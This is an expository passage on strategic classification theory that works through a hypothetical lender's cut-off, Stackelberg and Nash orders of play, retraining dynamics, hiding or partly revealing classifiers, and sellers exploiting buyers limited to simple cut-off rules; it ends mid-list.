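# Strategic classification: training a classifier against a sender who responds to it

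## What changes when the classified party responds to the classifier

Strategic classification is the branch of machine learning theory that studies classifiers whose subjects react to them. A bank scores loan applicants, and applicants who know how the score works take steps to raise it. A mail provider filters spam, and spammers reword their messages until they get through. In both cases, a receiver learns from past data how to classify what it observes, and a sender with something to gain from the outcome chooses its behaviour with the receiver's decisions in mind. When there are many senders, the literature usually calls them agents. Senders' reactions weaken the usual reason for trusting a classifier, which is that it did well on past cases.

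### The ordinary guarantee

A classifier is a rule that assigns a decision, such as accept or reject, to each observation. The receiver chooses a classifier from its hypothesis class, the set of rules it can fit directly to data. It chooses using training data, past observations labeled with the correct decision. A classifier's error is the probability that it misclassifies a new observation.

Learning theory studies when a rule that fits its training data will also work on new cases. The standard framework is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. Under the definition in Schapire and Lai's lecture notes *COS 511* (2014), an algorithm must, for any ε and δ the user picks, produce a rule with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples it needs may grow only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ.

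Their simplest case is a single cut-off. Observations are numbers, and the right answer is "accept" above some unknown point. The receiver puts its own cut-off anywhere that agrees with the training data, so it errs only on cases between the two cut-offs. Its error can exceed ε only if all m training examples missed a strip of probability ε on one side of the true cut-off. The chance of this is at most (1 − ε)^m for each side, so the total chance of failure is at most 2e^(−εm). To keep that chance at or below δ, m ≥ (1/ε) ln(2/δ) examples are enough. For 5 per cent error with 99 per cent confidence, that is 106 examples (own calculation).

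The argument works for any distribution D of observations, as long as the training examples and the later cases come independently from D. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) replaces the fixed D with a map from each deployed model to the distribution that results from deploying it. When the receiver fits a rule to one distribution and deploys it, the later cases then come from a different distribution.

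### A lender with one cut-off

A hypothetical lender sees one score per applicant (own calculation throughout). Initial scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and applicants who start at 0.5 or more are qualified, meaning they will repay. Each applicant can raise their score by up to 0.2 and does so only if it gets them accepted. Raising the score doesn't change their ability to repay.

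Suppose the lender trains on 106 scores collected before anyone knew the rule. With 99 per cent confidence, its cut-off falls between 0.45 and 0.55, as the PAC bound guarantees. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5 and the lender publishes it. Everyone with a true score from 0.3 to 0.5 now moves up to 0.5, and the lender wrongly admits 20 per cent of all applicants. A million training examples would not help, since they would only make a cut-off near 0.5 more certain.

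A cut-off t anywhere between 0.2 and 1 lets in everyone whose true score is at least t − 0.2, so the error is the distance between t and 0.7. At 0.7 the error is zero, because every qualified applicant can reach the cut-off and no unqualified applicant can. But those between 0.5 and 0.7, two fifths of the qualified, now have to game the score to get the loan they deserve. Their gaming does not harm the lender. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) makes the same point about binary classification in general, that manipulation harms the learner only when the correct decision is to reject the agent.

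Raising the cut-off also burdens qualified applicants. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines a classifier's social burden as the average cost that qualified people must bear to be accepted. It proves that any classifier that is more accurate than the best non-strategic rule once people have responded also imposes a higher burden. For the lender, the burden in units of score is (t − 0.5)² for cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.7. A cut-off of 0.6 removes half of the errors at a quarter of the burden of 0.7, so a lender who cares about both might well choose it. The theorem assumes that looking better always costs more and looking worse is free. Rosenfeld (2024), in the conference tutorial *Strategic ML*, is more hopeful about settings without that structure, where many equally accurate classifiers may exist and differ in burden. He reports a case in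 which penalizing burden during training halved it without reducing accuracy.

### Agents who alter their features at a cost

The lender is a simple case of the model that gave the field its name. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school uses the number of books for admissions, parents can buy an attic full of unread books. The number of books did predict how well children do, but it stops being informative once decisions depend on it. This is known in financial policy as Goodhart's law.

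Their model is a game between Jury, the receiver, and Contestant, who stands for the whole population of agents. Jury publishes a classifier f, whose value is +1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject". Contestant sees f and may change each set of features x into some other x′, at a price cost(x, x′) that both players know. The best response is

Δ(x) = the x′ that maximises f(x′) − cost(x, x′).

An agent gains 1 − (−1) = 2 by going from rejection to acceptance. An agent that f already accepts has nothing to gain, so it does not change its features. An agent that f rejects finds the lowest-cost x′ that f accepts and moves there if the cost is below 2; otherwise it also stays at x. Jury wants to minimize its strategic error, which is the probability that f's decision on the altered features, f(Δ(x)), differs from the true label of x. The "strategic maximum" is the highest accuracy any f can reach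 on this measure. The lender example fits this model if raising a score costs 10 per unit, so that a raise of 0.2 costs exactly 2.

How hard it is to approach the strategic maximum depends on the cost function. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for separable costs, where the cost of a move is the value of the destination minus the value of the starting point, or zero if that is negative. Books fit this form because going from 50 to 100 costs whatever 50 books cost. With separable costs, Jury only has to choose a cut-off on the cost scale and can ignore everything else about x. The algorithm tries each candidate cut-off, counts the training examples it would get wrong if everyone who starts no more than 2 below it got in, and keeps the best. In the lender example, the true boundary is at 5 on the cost scale, so the algorithm moves the cut-off up by 2 to 7, which corresponds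 to a score of 0.7. Hardt and colleagues also prove that for general costs, even ones that behave like ordinary distances, getting close to the strategic maximum is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP.

They also tested the method on 7,076 user posts from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assigned each of 15 features a cost by hand (low for the number of words, high for the number of followers) and deliberately gave the algorithm a wrong version of those costs. It still beat a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier, once agents gamed even slightly. They computed the agents' responses from the cost function rather than observing real spammers, so the result supports robustness to a mistaken cost estimate but is much weaker evidence about whether spammers best-respond at all.

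That last assumption is one of many. Rosenfeld lists more than a dozen, including that the classifier is public, that costs are the same for everyone, that the training data contain no gaming, and that changing x doesn't change the true label. Researchers have questioned most of them. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) uses the rational game as a baseline and departs from it to give a behaviourally realistic account. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) stresses that some features cause the outcome, so an agent who changes them can really improve. For example, paying off debts makes an applicant a better risk, but opening extra credit lines to raise the score probably doesn't.

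### An informed sender whose action carries information

Economists start from a different model. In *Machine Learning for Strategic Inference* (Cho and Libgober, 2021), the sender knows a hidden state θ that the receiver does not, and has no original features to disguise. The sender takes an action p according to a strategy that gives the probability of each action in each state. The receiver sees p but not θ and makes a decision, such as whether to accept or reject. Both payoffs may depend on the state, the action and the decision.

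The examples come from textbook economics. A worker who knows her own productivity chooses how much education to get, and education costs productive workers less. The employer must guess her productivity from her schooling and pay her accordingly. A seller who knows what a good is worth sets a price, and the buyer must infer the good's worth from that price. A shipping company that knows how risky its business is this period proposes an insurance contract, and the insurer accepts or declines.

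In the insurance case, whether the insurer should accept the same proposal depends on which routes the company makes it for. Suppose the chance of a loss is 10 per cent on safe routes and 30 per cent on risky ones, both are equally common, and the company proposes a policy that costs 25 and pays 100 after a loss (own calculation). If the company proposes this policy on every route, the insurer expects to pay out 20 and should accept. If it proposes the same policy only on risky routes, the insurer expects to pay out 30 and should decline. The insurer breaks even, and its best answer changes, when the company proposes the policy on all risky routes and exactly a third of the safe ones.

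Cho and Libgober call the correct decision the rational label: what a fully informed Bayesian receiver would do after seeing p, given the sender's strategy. Nobody hands this label to the learner. The data consist of past actions and the payoffs that followed, and a single payoff is weak evidence. Even when accepting is right, the insurer in the example loses 75 in one period out of five. The algorithm has to construct the labels from averages before it can fit anything to them, and it can only fit rules from a limited class. (Cho and Libgober get around that limit with boosting, which combines many weak rules by weighted vote.)

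| | Agents who alter features | Informed sender |
|---|---|---|
| Main source | Hardt and colleagues | Cho and Libgober |
| Sender starts with | Features that have a true label | Private knowledge of a state |
| Sender chooses | Altered features | An action for each state, possibly at random |
| What restrains the sender | The cost of the change | The effect of the action on its own payoff |
| Right decision depends on | The original features | The action and the strategy behind it |
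| Receiver learns from | Unaltered features with true labels | Past actions and resulting payoffs |
| Commitment | Receiver publishes a classifier, agents respond | Sender commits to a strategy, receiver to an algorithm, at the same time |

This difference affects which results carry over from one model to the other. In the model of Hardt and colleagues, gaming obscures a fact about each applicant, and a well-chosen cut-off can sometimes recover it completely, as 0.7 does. With an informed sender, by contrast, the sender's strategy determines what each action means. If the shipping company uses the same proposal on both kinds of route, no classifier can tell the routes apart, and the receiver can do no better than choose the response that is best on average.

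### Equilibrium, regret and retraining

Both models borrow their solution concepts from game theory. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits first, and the follower adapts. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, describe the usual version, in which the decision-maker leads. The Stackelberg equilibrium is then the model with the lowest loss after agents have best-responded to it. For the lender, this is the cut-off of 0.7. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody commits first, and each player's choice is a best response to the other's. The lender's cut-off of 0.5 cannot be part of one, because once the unqualified have bunched at exactly 0.5, the lender would do better with a cut-off just above it. The cut-off of 0.7 and the responses to it do form a Nash equilibrium, though in other games the two kinds of equilibrium can differ.

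For a learner who makes repeated decisions, regret is the total loss minus the loss of the best fixed rule in hindsight. In a strategic setting, the fixed rule's loss can be calculated in two ways, which *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2019) distinguishes. External regret tests the fixed rule on the behaviour the learner recorded. Stackelberg regret, a term from *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), tests it on the behaviour that rule would have provoked. Suppose the lender has always used a cut-off of 0.5. On the recorded scores, a cut-off of 0.501 looks almost perfect because it turns away everyone who bunched at 0.5. If the lender had used 0.501, applicants would have bunched there instead, and the error would have been 19.9 per cent (own calculation).

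A common way to handle drifting data is to retrain the classifier on the data that arrived under the previous one, deploy it, and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so that refitting returns the same model. A stable model may not be performatively optimal, which means having the lowest loss of any model once the response to each model is taken into account. In the lender's case, the first refit raises the cut-off slightly above 0.5.

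### A sender with aims of its own

Training against the worst case, as research on adversarial robustness does, assumes an opponent who gains from any error. That assumption doesn't fit the students and spammers whom Chen and colleagues have in mind, who want to be accepted and don't care whether the classifier is accurate. Hardt and colleagues reject the zero-sum view for a similar reason, since a good student's admission to a good college benefits both sides.

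In the lender example, an adversary who can shift any score by 0.2 in either direction will lift unqualified applicants over the cut-off and push qualified ones under it, which no applicant would do to himself. Against this adversary, every cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 has an error of 40 per cent, and no other cut-off does better (own calculation). A designer who prepares for the worst case therefore has no reason to prefer 0.7 to 0.5, although against real applicants a cut-off of 0.7 makes no errors and one of 0.5 has an error of 20 per cent.

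Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, measured how much accuracy a network loses when it is trained against worst-case attacks. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. The network classified 79.8 per cent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 93.1 per cent for one trained in the ordinary way. Its accuracy fell to 45.5 per cent under worst-case attack, but averaged 69.9 per cent against opponents who wanted only one particular wrong label for each class, and 58.5 per cent against those who would accept any of three.

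Many cases lie between an opponent who wants any error and a population in which everyone wants to be accepted. In *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2020) observe that most earlier work had studied only those two extremes, and offer a framework that covers both. Ehrenberg and colleagues let the designer specify a set of aims the opponent might have and train against all of them. A small set preserves more accuracy on data the opponent hasn't altered, but leaves the classifier vulnerable if the opponent wants something outside the set.

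## Decide who commits, who adapts and what each side sees

Saying that a classifier "converges" on strategic data means little unless you also state the order of play. The lender with one cut-off can end up with an error of zero, 10 per cent or almost 20 per cent on the same applicants, depending on who commits first and who adapts.

### Retraining the lender's cut-off

Suppose the lender starts with a cut-off of 0.5 and refits it after every round of applications (own calculation throughout). It can move the cut-off in steps of 0.001. Applicants know the current cut-off and respond to it before each refit. The lender sees only their altered scores, but it later learns who was qualified, even among those it rejected.

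The first refit moves the cut-off to 0.501, which would have turned away everyone who had bunched at 0.5. Applicants then bunch at 0.501, and the lender raises the cut-off again. But each new bunch contains more qualified applicants, because some who used to pass without effort now have to move too. At a cut-off t between 0.5 and 0.7, unqualified applicants in the bunch make up 0.7 − t of the population and qualified ones make up t − 0.5. These shares are equal at 0.6. Another step would gain the lender nothing, so it stops after 100 refits, with an error of 10 per cent.

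A lender who starts anywhere from 0.6 to 0.7 stays there. Each cut-off t in this range is performatively stable and has an error of 0.7 − t, which falls from 10 per cent at 0.6 to zero at 0.7. A lender who starts below 0.5 moves to 0.5 at the first refit. A lender who starts above 0.7 also moves to 0.5, because the qualified applicants who can't reach the cut-off leave their scores alone and so reveal the true boundary. From any starting point outside the stable range, the cut-off eventually climbs to 0.6. Retraining thus tends to lead to the least accurate stable cut-off, though this cut-off also burdens qualified applicants least. A lender who commits in advance and knows that applicants can add 0.2 to their scores goes straight to 0.7 and makes no errors.

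Even at a resting point, the lender stays put only if its rule for breaking ties favours the current cut-off. When the cut-off is 0.6, nobody has a recorded score between 0.4 and 0.6, since everyone in that range has moved up. Every cut-off in the gap makes the same decisions on the recorded data, so the lender has no reason in the data to prefer 0.6. In ordinary learning, it is common to pick the middle of such a gap to leave a margin on both sides. Here that rule moves the cut-off to 0.5, from which it climbs again, and the lender enters a cycle of 101 rounds with an average error of 15 per cent. Starting at 0.7 leads to the same cycle, because the rule moves the cut-off to 0.6 and then to 0.5.

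Honest applicants also upset the resting points. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) proves that performatively stable classifiers cease to exist in the standard model once any positive fraction of agents, chosen at random, is non-strategic. In the lender's case, suppose one applicant in a hundred never games. Some qualified people then remain visible between 0.5 and 0.6, and at some point the lender does better by dropping to 0.5 to admit them. The cut-off climbs to just under 0.6, falls back and climbs again. (General results on when retraining settles assume a smooth loss, which a count of errors is not.)

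### Update speed decides who leads

In this example applicants always finish adapting before the lender refits. Zrnic and colleagues drop that assumption and let both sides learn over time. In their model the receiver chooses parameters w, and the agents together choose a behaviour μ, such as how far to shift their features. This behaviour determines the data the receiver sees. The receiver's average loss is L(μ, w) and the agents' is R(μ, w), and neither side knows the other's loss function. Agents revise their behaviour at fixed intervals. The receiver is "proactive" if it updates more slowly than the agents and "reactive" if it updates faster. In each epoch, the slower side moves once and the faster side then makes τ updates.

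The side that adapts more slowly acts as the Stackelberg leader. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers do best to write messages that get past that filter. If the provider retrains every couple of hours and spammers revise their messages once a week, most of the filters each batch faces will have been fitted to that batch. Spammers should then choose their messages by anticipating the filter that the provider will train in response.

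A proactive receiver can't calculate how agents will respond to a model it has never deployed, so it deploys a slightly perturbed model, waits an epoch, measures its loss and uses the result to choose the next step. The lender could do this by hand. It would hold the cut-off at 0.5 until applicants had adapted and find an error of 20 per cent, then hold it at 0.52 and find 18 per cent. It would keep raising the cut-off until the error stopped falling, which would happen at a cut-off of 0.7 (own calculation).

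Zrnic and colleagues prove that this works under several conditions. The receiver's loss must be bounded and must not jump when agents change their behaviour slightly. Its loss after the agents' best response must also be free of jumps, and convex in w. The agents must have vanishing regret, meaning that their average loss against a fixed model approaches the lowest possible. As epochs grow longer, the receiver's total loss over T epochs then exceeds its total at the Stackelberg equilibrium it leads by at most order √d · T^(3/4), where d is the number of parameters. The average excess shrinks like T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many epochs (own calculation), which is slow if each epoch lasts long enough for a population to adapt. A fixed epoch length is enough when agents improve by gradient descent on a sufficiently curved loss, their best response changes gradually with the model,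 and they start each epoch where they left off.

For a reactive receiver, the theorem requires the receiver's learning method to converge to the best fit within each epoch. The agents must have vanishing regret when the receiver's reaction is taken into account, and they must adjust continuously to what has happened so far. Both sides' average losses then approach those of the equilibrium in which the agents lead, though the theorem gives no rate. Together, the two theorems mean that a receiver who can choose its update frequency can reach either Stackelberg equilibrium.

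*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) relates this work to an earlier distinction between greedy deployment, which releases a new model at every step, and lazy deployment, which makes several updates before each release. Lazy deployment slows the receiver down, but whether the receiver leads still depends on how quickly the agents adapt.

### When following is better

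In a zero-sum game, following is never worse than leading, because the follower sees the other side's choice. Strategic classification is usually not zero-sum, so Zrnic and colleagues work out two examples.

The first is linear regression. Agents all shift their features by the same amount, up to a budget B, to raise the outcome that the receiver predicts for them. In an example with one feature, a true weight of 1 and a budget of 2 (own calculation from the paper's formulas), agents use their whole budget if the receiver leads, whatever weight it sets. The receiver therefore cuts the weight to 0.2, which gives it an excess loss of 0.4 and the agents a gain of 0.4. If the agents lead, they shift by only 1, because a larger shift would make the receiver put less weight on the feature. The receiver then sets a weight of 0.5. Its excess loss falls to 0.25 and the agents' gain rises to 0.5, so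 both sides are better off with less manipulation. With a budget of 1 or less, the order makes no difference.

This example depends on the regression having no constant term. A receiver who could fit a constant term would subtract the common shift and have no excess loss under either order (own calculation). The example shows that both sides can prefer the reversed order, but it is weak evidence of how often they do.

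The other example, logistic regression, is more convincing. Only agents with a negative label move, and the original data can have any distribution. Neither side ever does worse when the agents lead. A receiver that leads faces the most damaging shift against whatever weights it picks, whereas one that follows can fit its weights to a shift the agents have already chosen. In simulations with 100 data points and 50,000 epochs of 200 fast updates each, both sides had lower losses when the agents led if the budget was 2 and 10 or 50 per cent of labels were positive. With 90 per cent positive labels, or a budget of 1, the two equilibria coincided. Replacing the budget with a quadratic penalty on manipulation gave a similar pattern, and the gap narrowed as the penalty increased. Both sides were optimization algorithms, so the results illustrate the theorems and don't test how people behave.

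In the lender's case, the reversed order gives the worst result of any arrangement (own calculation). Suppose the lender refits constantly and applicants move first as a bloc. Of those with true scores from 0.3 to 0.5, 99 in every 100 add exactly 0.2. Their scores then spread out among those of the honest applicants between 0.5 and 0.7, instead of bunching at the cut-off. At every score in that range the qualified slightly outnumber the gamers, so the lender's best cut-off is 0.5 and the error is 19.8 per cent.

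The plan requires discipline, though, because most of the gamers could save effort by stopping at 0.5. If many did, the bunch would reappear and the lender would raise its cutoff. Zrnic and colleagues treat the agents as a single player, which makes most sense when agents can coordinate. They cite ride-hailing drivers who went offline together until the shortage raised prices, then came back. A single loan applicant has no such influence over a bank's model, and so has no reason to hold back for fear of changing it.

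Faster retraining can also backfire for other reasons. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models populations of lenders and borrowers in which successful strategies spread. Lenders set a low, medium or high threshold, and unqualified borrowers either fake information at a low cost or improve at a higher one. In this model, faster retraining can lead to states in which gaming by unqualified borrowers prevails. This does not contradict the theorems, because these lenders compete with one another and don't compute best responses, but it is a reason not to assume that faster retraining is generally safer.

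Zrnic and colleagues also assume that the agents' speed is fixed and that the receiver can estimate it. If agents can choose their speed and both sides want to lead, each side may slow down to become the leader, and they might never interact.

### Hiding the classifier

Many lenders keep their scoring rules secret, so applicants respond to a guess. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) consider agents who see only past classifiers, as students see last year's admission cut-offs, and respond to a weighted average of them. Hiding the current classifier can greatly increase the receiver's worst-case number of mistakes, partly because agents with a mistaken idea of the rule may move even when they cannot get accepted. The standard model assumes that agents who cannot get accepted stay where they are, which shows the receiver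 their true features.

In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) study agents who estimate a hidden classifier from examples of its decisions. The receiver has trained the classifier to withstand gaming by people who know it, and hopes it will also hold up against people who know it only roughly. What the paper calls the "price of opacity" is the classifier's error when agents respond to their estimate minus its error when they respond to the actual classifier.

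A small misunderstanding about the cut-off can greatly increase the lender's error. Suppose the hidden cut-off is 0.7 and applicants think it is 0.69 (own calculation). Qualified applicants with true scores below 0.69 raise their scores only to 0.69, and those between 0.69 and 0.7 see no need to move. The lender rejects them all, so its error rises from zero to 20 per cent. If applicants think the cut-off is 0.71, only those between 0.5 and 0.51 give up, and the error is 1 per cent.

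The effect of hiding the cut-off depends on how high it is. When applicants slightly underestimate a hidden cut-off t between 0.5 and 0.7, the lender rejects everyone whose true score is below t, so its error is t − 0.5. With a public cut-off, the error would be 0.7 − t. The difference, called the price of opacity, is 2t − 1.2. Secrecy therefore raises the error by 20 percentage points at 0.7, where the lender has allowed for gaming, makes no difference at 0.6, and lowers the error by 20 points at 0.5, where the lender has made no allowance.

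Ghalme and colleagues give a general condition under which hiding the classifier increases the receiver's error. They prove that the receiver accepts everyone whose outcome depends on whether the classifier is public if it is public, and rejects them all if it is hidden. Some of those acceptances would be mistakes, but no more than the public classifier's total error. If the group is more than twice as large as that error, hiding the classifier therefore creates more mistakes than it corrects. For the lender, the group is 20 per cent of applicants and the public classifier's error is 0.7 − t, so the condition holds exactly when t is above 0.6.

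Ghalme and colleagues also measured the price on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site, using the algorithm of Hardt and colleagues. When agents knew the classifier, accuracy was close to the 84 per cent that an ordinary linear classifier reaches if nobody games it. When each agent had only a few examples to learn from, accuracy was about 9 points lower, and the classifier rejected roughly half of the creditworthy applicants it would have accepted had they known the rule. With 4,096 examples each, the loss was still about 4 points. People with few contacts on the site's social network had fewer examples and so were at greater risk of such rejections. The labels were Prosper's own risk grades and the agents' responses were simulated, so the figures indicate how large the effect is under the model. Ghalme and colleagues also constructed a mixture of two normal distributions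 for which the price stayed negative however many examples agents saw.

### Revealing part of the rule

A receiver can also disclose part of the rule. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) study agents who share a prior belief about which classifier is in use. The receiver may announce a set of classifiers that includes the real one, much as an employer might tell candidates that the interview will cover lists and binary trees. Each agent then weighs the probability of acceptance against the cost of changing its features.

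In one of their examples, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, agents are qualified from 1.9 up, and agents will raise their scores by up to 1 to be certain of acceptance. The best public cut-off is 2, the top of the scale, but it still admits everyone who starts at 1 or above, so its accuracy is 55 per cent. If agents instead think there is a 90 per cent chance that the cut-off is 1.8 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 2, unqualified agents go no further than 1.8, or stay put if they are already above it. Going on to 2 would add only 10 percentage points to their chance of acceptance, which justifies a raise of only 0.1, and they would need a larger one. Qualified agents need a raise of at most 0.1, so they go on to 2, and a real cut-off of 2 makes no errors. The receiver doesn't need to tell agents anything in this example, because they already consider only those two cut-offs possible.

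Partial disclosure can also beat both silence and full disclosure. Suppose the lender cannot change its cut-off of 0.6, and applicants think it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.75 (own calculation, in line with the solution Cohen and colleagues give for uniform beliefs). Applicants would raise their score by up to 0.2 for certain acceptance, so they would raise it by up to 0.01 for each 5 percentage points this adds to their probability of acceptance.

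| What the lender says | What applicants do | Error |
|---|---|---|
| "The cut-off is 0.6" | Everyone from 0.4 up gets in | 10% |
| Nothing | Nobody moves, since each 0.01 adds only 4 points | 10% |
| "It is between 0.6 and 0.7" | Everyone from 0.5 up reaches 0.7, since each 0.01 adds 10 points | 0% |

The announcement works because it makes applicants behave as if the cut-off were 0.7. A lender who could change the cut-off would get the same result by publishing 0.7. The announcement helps the lender only until applicants work out that 0.6 is enough. Finding the best announcement is NP-hard for arbitrary beliefs, although Cohen and colleagues have an efficient algorithm for uniform beliefs.

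They show that for cut-off rules at least as strict as the true boundary, full disclosure always minimizes the share of qualified people whom the receiver rejects. But a receiver who stays silent never admits a larger share of unqualified people than one who discloses fully. A receiver who loses far more from a bad acceptance than from a bad rejection therefore has an argument for secrecy.

One argument against hiding the rule is that it can leak. Ghalme and colleagues mention a campaign in Germany that collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the SCHUFA credit score. A receiver who hides its rule also doesn't know what agents believe the rule is, so it can't predict its own error. Ghalme and colleagues prove that the receiver regains a PAC-style guarantee if it knows how agents form their estimate of the rule, but few receivers will know that. Publishing the classifier is probably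 the better default for a receiver who has already made it robust to gaming.

### What to specify before reading a guarantee

A guarantee for a strategic learner is hard to interpret without answers to these questions:

- Who commits first, and to what: a classifier, a learning algorithm or a pattern of behaviour?
- How often does each side update, and can either side change its speed?
- Does the sender see the current classifier, past classifiers, examples of decisions or a partial description?
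- Does the receiver see original or altered features, and does it learn the true labels of those it rejects?
- How does the receiver choose among rules that fit equally well, and what does a sender do when no move would get it accepted?
- Does the guarantee measure error on recorded behaviour or on the behaviour the rule would provoke, and does it count both kinds of error equally?

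## Choosing the set of rules: how a sender exploits rules that are too simple

Once the order of play is set, the designer has to choose the receiver's hypothesis class. In ordinary learning, a class is good enough if it contains the right rule, or one close to it, and is small enough to learn from the available data. These conditions are not enough when the sender is informed, because the sender can pick a strategy whose right rule lies outside the class.

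### A monopolist and buyers with one cut-off

The idea comes from *On Price Recognition and Computational Complexity in a Monopolistic Model* (Rubinstein, 1993). A monopolist sells to buyers who differ only in how well they can process a price. Processing a price can be hard because a real offer is often a long list of product features, payment terms and warranties, as Rubinstein notes in the 1991 working paper of the same title. Some buyers can split the range of prices at only one point, and must treat all prices on the same side alike. They know the seller's pricing policy and choose the best such rule. Other buyers can split the range at two points.

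Cho and Libgober turn the limited buyers into a learning algorithm that fits single cut-offs to past prices and payoffs, and make the other buyers fully rational. The following numbers meet their conditions (own calculation throughout). A good is worth 10 in the low state and 20 in the high state. Both states are equally likely, and only the seller knows which one holds. In the low state each unit costs the seller 5. In the high state it costs 24 to serve a cut-off buyer and 12 to serve a rational one, and 70 per cent of buyers use cut-offs. In the high state the seller therefore wants to sell to the rational buyers only, but it can't tell the two groups apart. (Rubinstein gets the same conflict by letting the unit cost jump once sales pass a certain quantity, so the cost needn't depend on who the buyer is.)

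If every buyer were rational, the seller could do no better than charge 10 in the low state, charge 20 in the high state and sell only in the low state, for a profit of 2.5 per buyer per period. Any price above 10 that attracts rational buyers must sometimes signal the high state, and then everyone buys. Serving everyone in the high state costs an average of 20.4 per buyer, which is more than the good is worth to them.

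Now suppose the seller charges 19.9 in the high state. In the low state it charges 9.8 with probability 0.95 and 15 with probability 0.05, so a price of 15 always means the good is worth only 10. The best response is to buy at 9.8, refuse at 15 and buy at 19.9, but no rule with a single cut-off can do that.

| Buyer's rule | Gain at 9.8 | Gain at 15 | Gain at 19.9 | Total per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
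| Buy only at 9.8 | 0.095 | 0 | 0 | 0.095 |
| Buy only at 19.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Always buy | 0.095 | −0.125 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Buy at 9.8 and 19.9, refuse 15 (unavailable) | 0.095 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.145 |

The other single cut-offs earn nothing or lose money. The cut-off buyer therefore buys at 9.8 and refuses everything from 15 up, while the rational buyer buys at both 9.8 and 19.9. The seller earns 2.28 from sales at 9.8 and 1.185 from rational buyers at 19.9, for a total of about 3.47 instead of 2.5.

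Nobody ever pays 15. Rubinstein calls this price a trap because the limited buyer can make only one distinction and uses it to avoid paying 15, so the buyer cannot also recognise when a high price is worth paying.

### Misspecification that the sender creates

A learner is misspecified if the truth lies outside its hypothesis class, the set of rules or models it can consider. In the monopoly example, misspecification depends on the seller, whereas economists usually treat it as a fixed flaw in the learner. When the seller charges 10 and 20, the rational rule is a single cut-off: buy at 10 and refuse anything higher. A designer who checked the hypothesis class against data from that equilibrium would find a perfect fit. The class becomes inadequate only when the seller switches to three prices, and the seller switches because the class is limited.

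Cho and Libgober generalise the example in their Proposition 5.12. It covers games with two states in which the receiver accepts or rejects, and it requires that:

- the sender's favourite outcome is acceptance of some action in the low state and rejection of a higher action in the high state;
- the receiver is indifferent about accepting that higher action in the high state, and doesn't lose by accepting the lower one in the low state;
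- accepting becomes less attractive as the action rises. (The proposition prints "increasing", but the proof needs the gain to fall.)

If the receiver can use only single cut-offs, the sender can get arbitrarily close to its favourite outcome, even where a rational receiver would not allow it.

The proof builds the three-price strategy and gives two conditions for it to work. First, the buyer's expected gain at the high price must be smaller than the gain conceded in the low state (here 0.5 × 0.1 against 0.5 × 0.2). Second, the probability of the trap in the low state must be between 0.2/5.2 (about 0.04) and 0.5. Above 0.5, the low price would be so rare that buyers would rather buy at 19.9. The lower limit makes always buying worse even than buying only at 19.9. This limit is stricter than necessary, since cut-off buyers already refuse 19.9 once the trap's probability exceeds 0.02 (own calculation).

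The seller can shrink the concessions and the trap together. With prices of 9.98, 15 and 19.99, and a trap probability of half a per cent, its profit is about 3.68, close to the limit of 3.7 (own calculation). But the buyer's best and second-best rules then differ by only 0.005 per period, and the trap appears once in 400 periods, so an algorithm that learns from data would take far longer to settle on the cut-off the seller wants. This delay doesn't affect the proposition, which concerns long-run averages.

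Both papers let the seller commit to its pricing policy. Without commitment, the seller would be tempted to skip the trap, because charging 15 in the low state means selling nothing when it could have sold at 9.8. But a patient seller facing a learner has a reason to keep the trap even without commitment. If 15 disappeared from the data, the cut-off buyers would learn to buy at every price, and the seller's profit would fall to 2.15 (own calculation).

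### Errors and losses

The cut-off buyer makes the wrong decision whenever the price is 19.9, which is half the time, but these mistakes cost it only 0.05 per period. It earns more than in the equilibrium with prices of 10 and 20, where buyers get nothing, because the seller has to concede small margins to steer it. The seller's extra profit comes from trade with rational buyers, who value the good at 20 when it costs 12 to serve them, rather than from the cut-off buyer's losses. In this literature, "exploitation" means that the sender profits from the receiver's limits, whether or not the receiver loses much.

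How much poorer the receiver ends up depends on what it minimizes. Suppose the cut-off buyers minimize the share of wrong decisions, whatever each one costs. Against the three prices above they would always buy, since that is right 97.5 per cent of the time, and the seller's profit would drop to about 2.2. But the seller has a better plan against such buyers. It charges 19.9 in the high state. In the low state it charges 9.8 with probability 0.52 and 19.8 with probability 0.48. Always buying is now wrong in 24 per cent of periods, and the next-best cut-off in 26 per cent, so the buyers still always buy, even when the price is 19.8 and the good is worth 10. The seller earns about 3.48, and each cut-off buyer loses 2.25 per period (own calculation). A receiver limited to simple rules should at least weight its errors by what they cost.

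### Why a few more cut-offs don't help

A buyer with two cut-offs escapes the three-price plan by refusing only prices in the middle of the range. Cho and Libgober argue that the sender can then choose a strategy that calls for three cut-offs, and so on for any finite number. They only sketch the argument, but it is easy to confirm for small numbers of cut-offs.

Suppose the limited buyers have two cut-offs, and the seller adds a price of 25, which it charges in 5 per cent of high-state periods (own calculation). The right response is now to buy at 9.8, refuse 15, buy at 19.9 and refuse 25, which takes three cut-offs. With only two, the buyer has to choose:

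- buying only at 9.8 earns 0.095;
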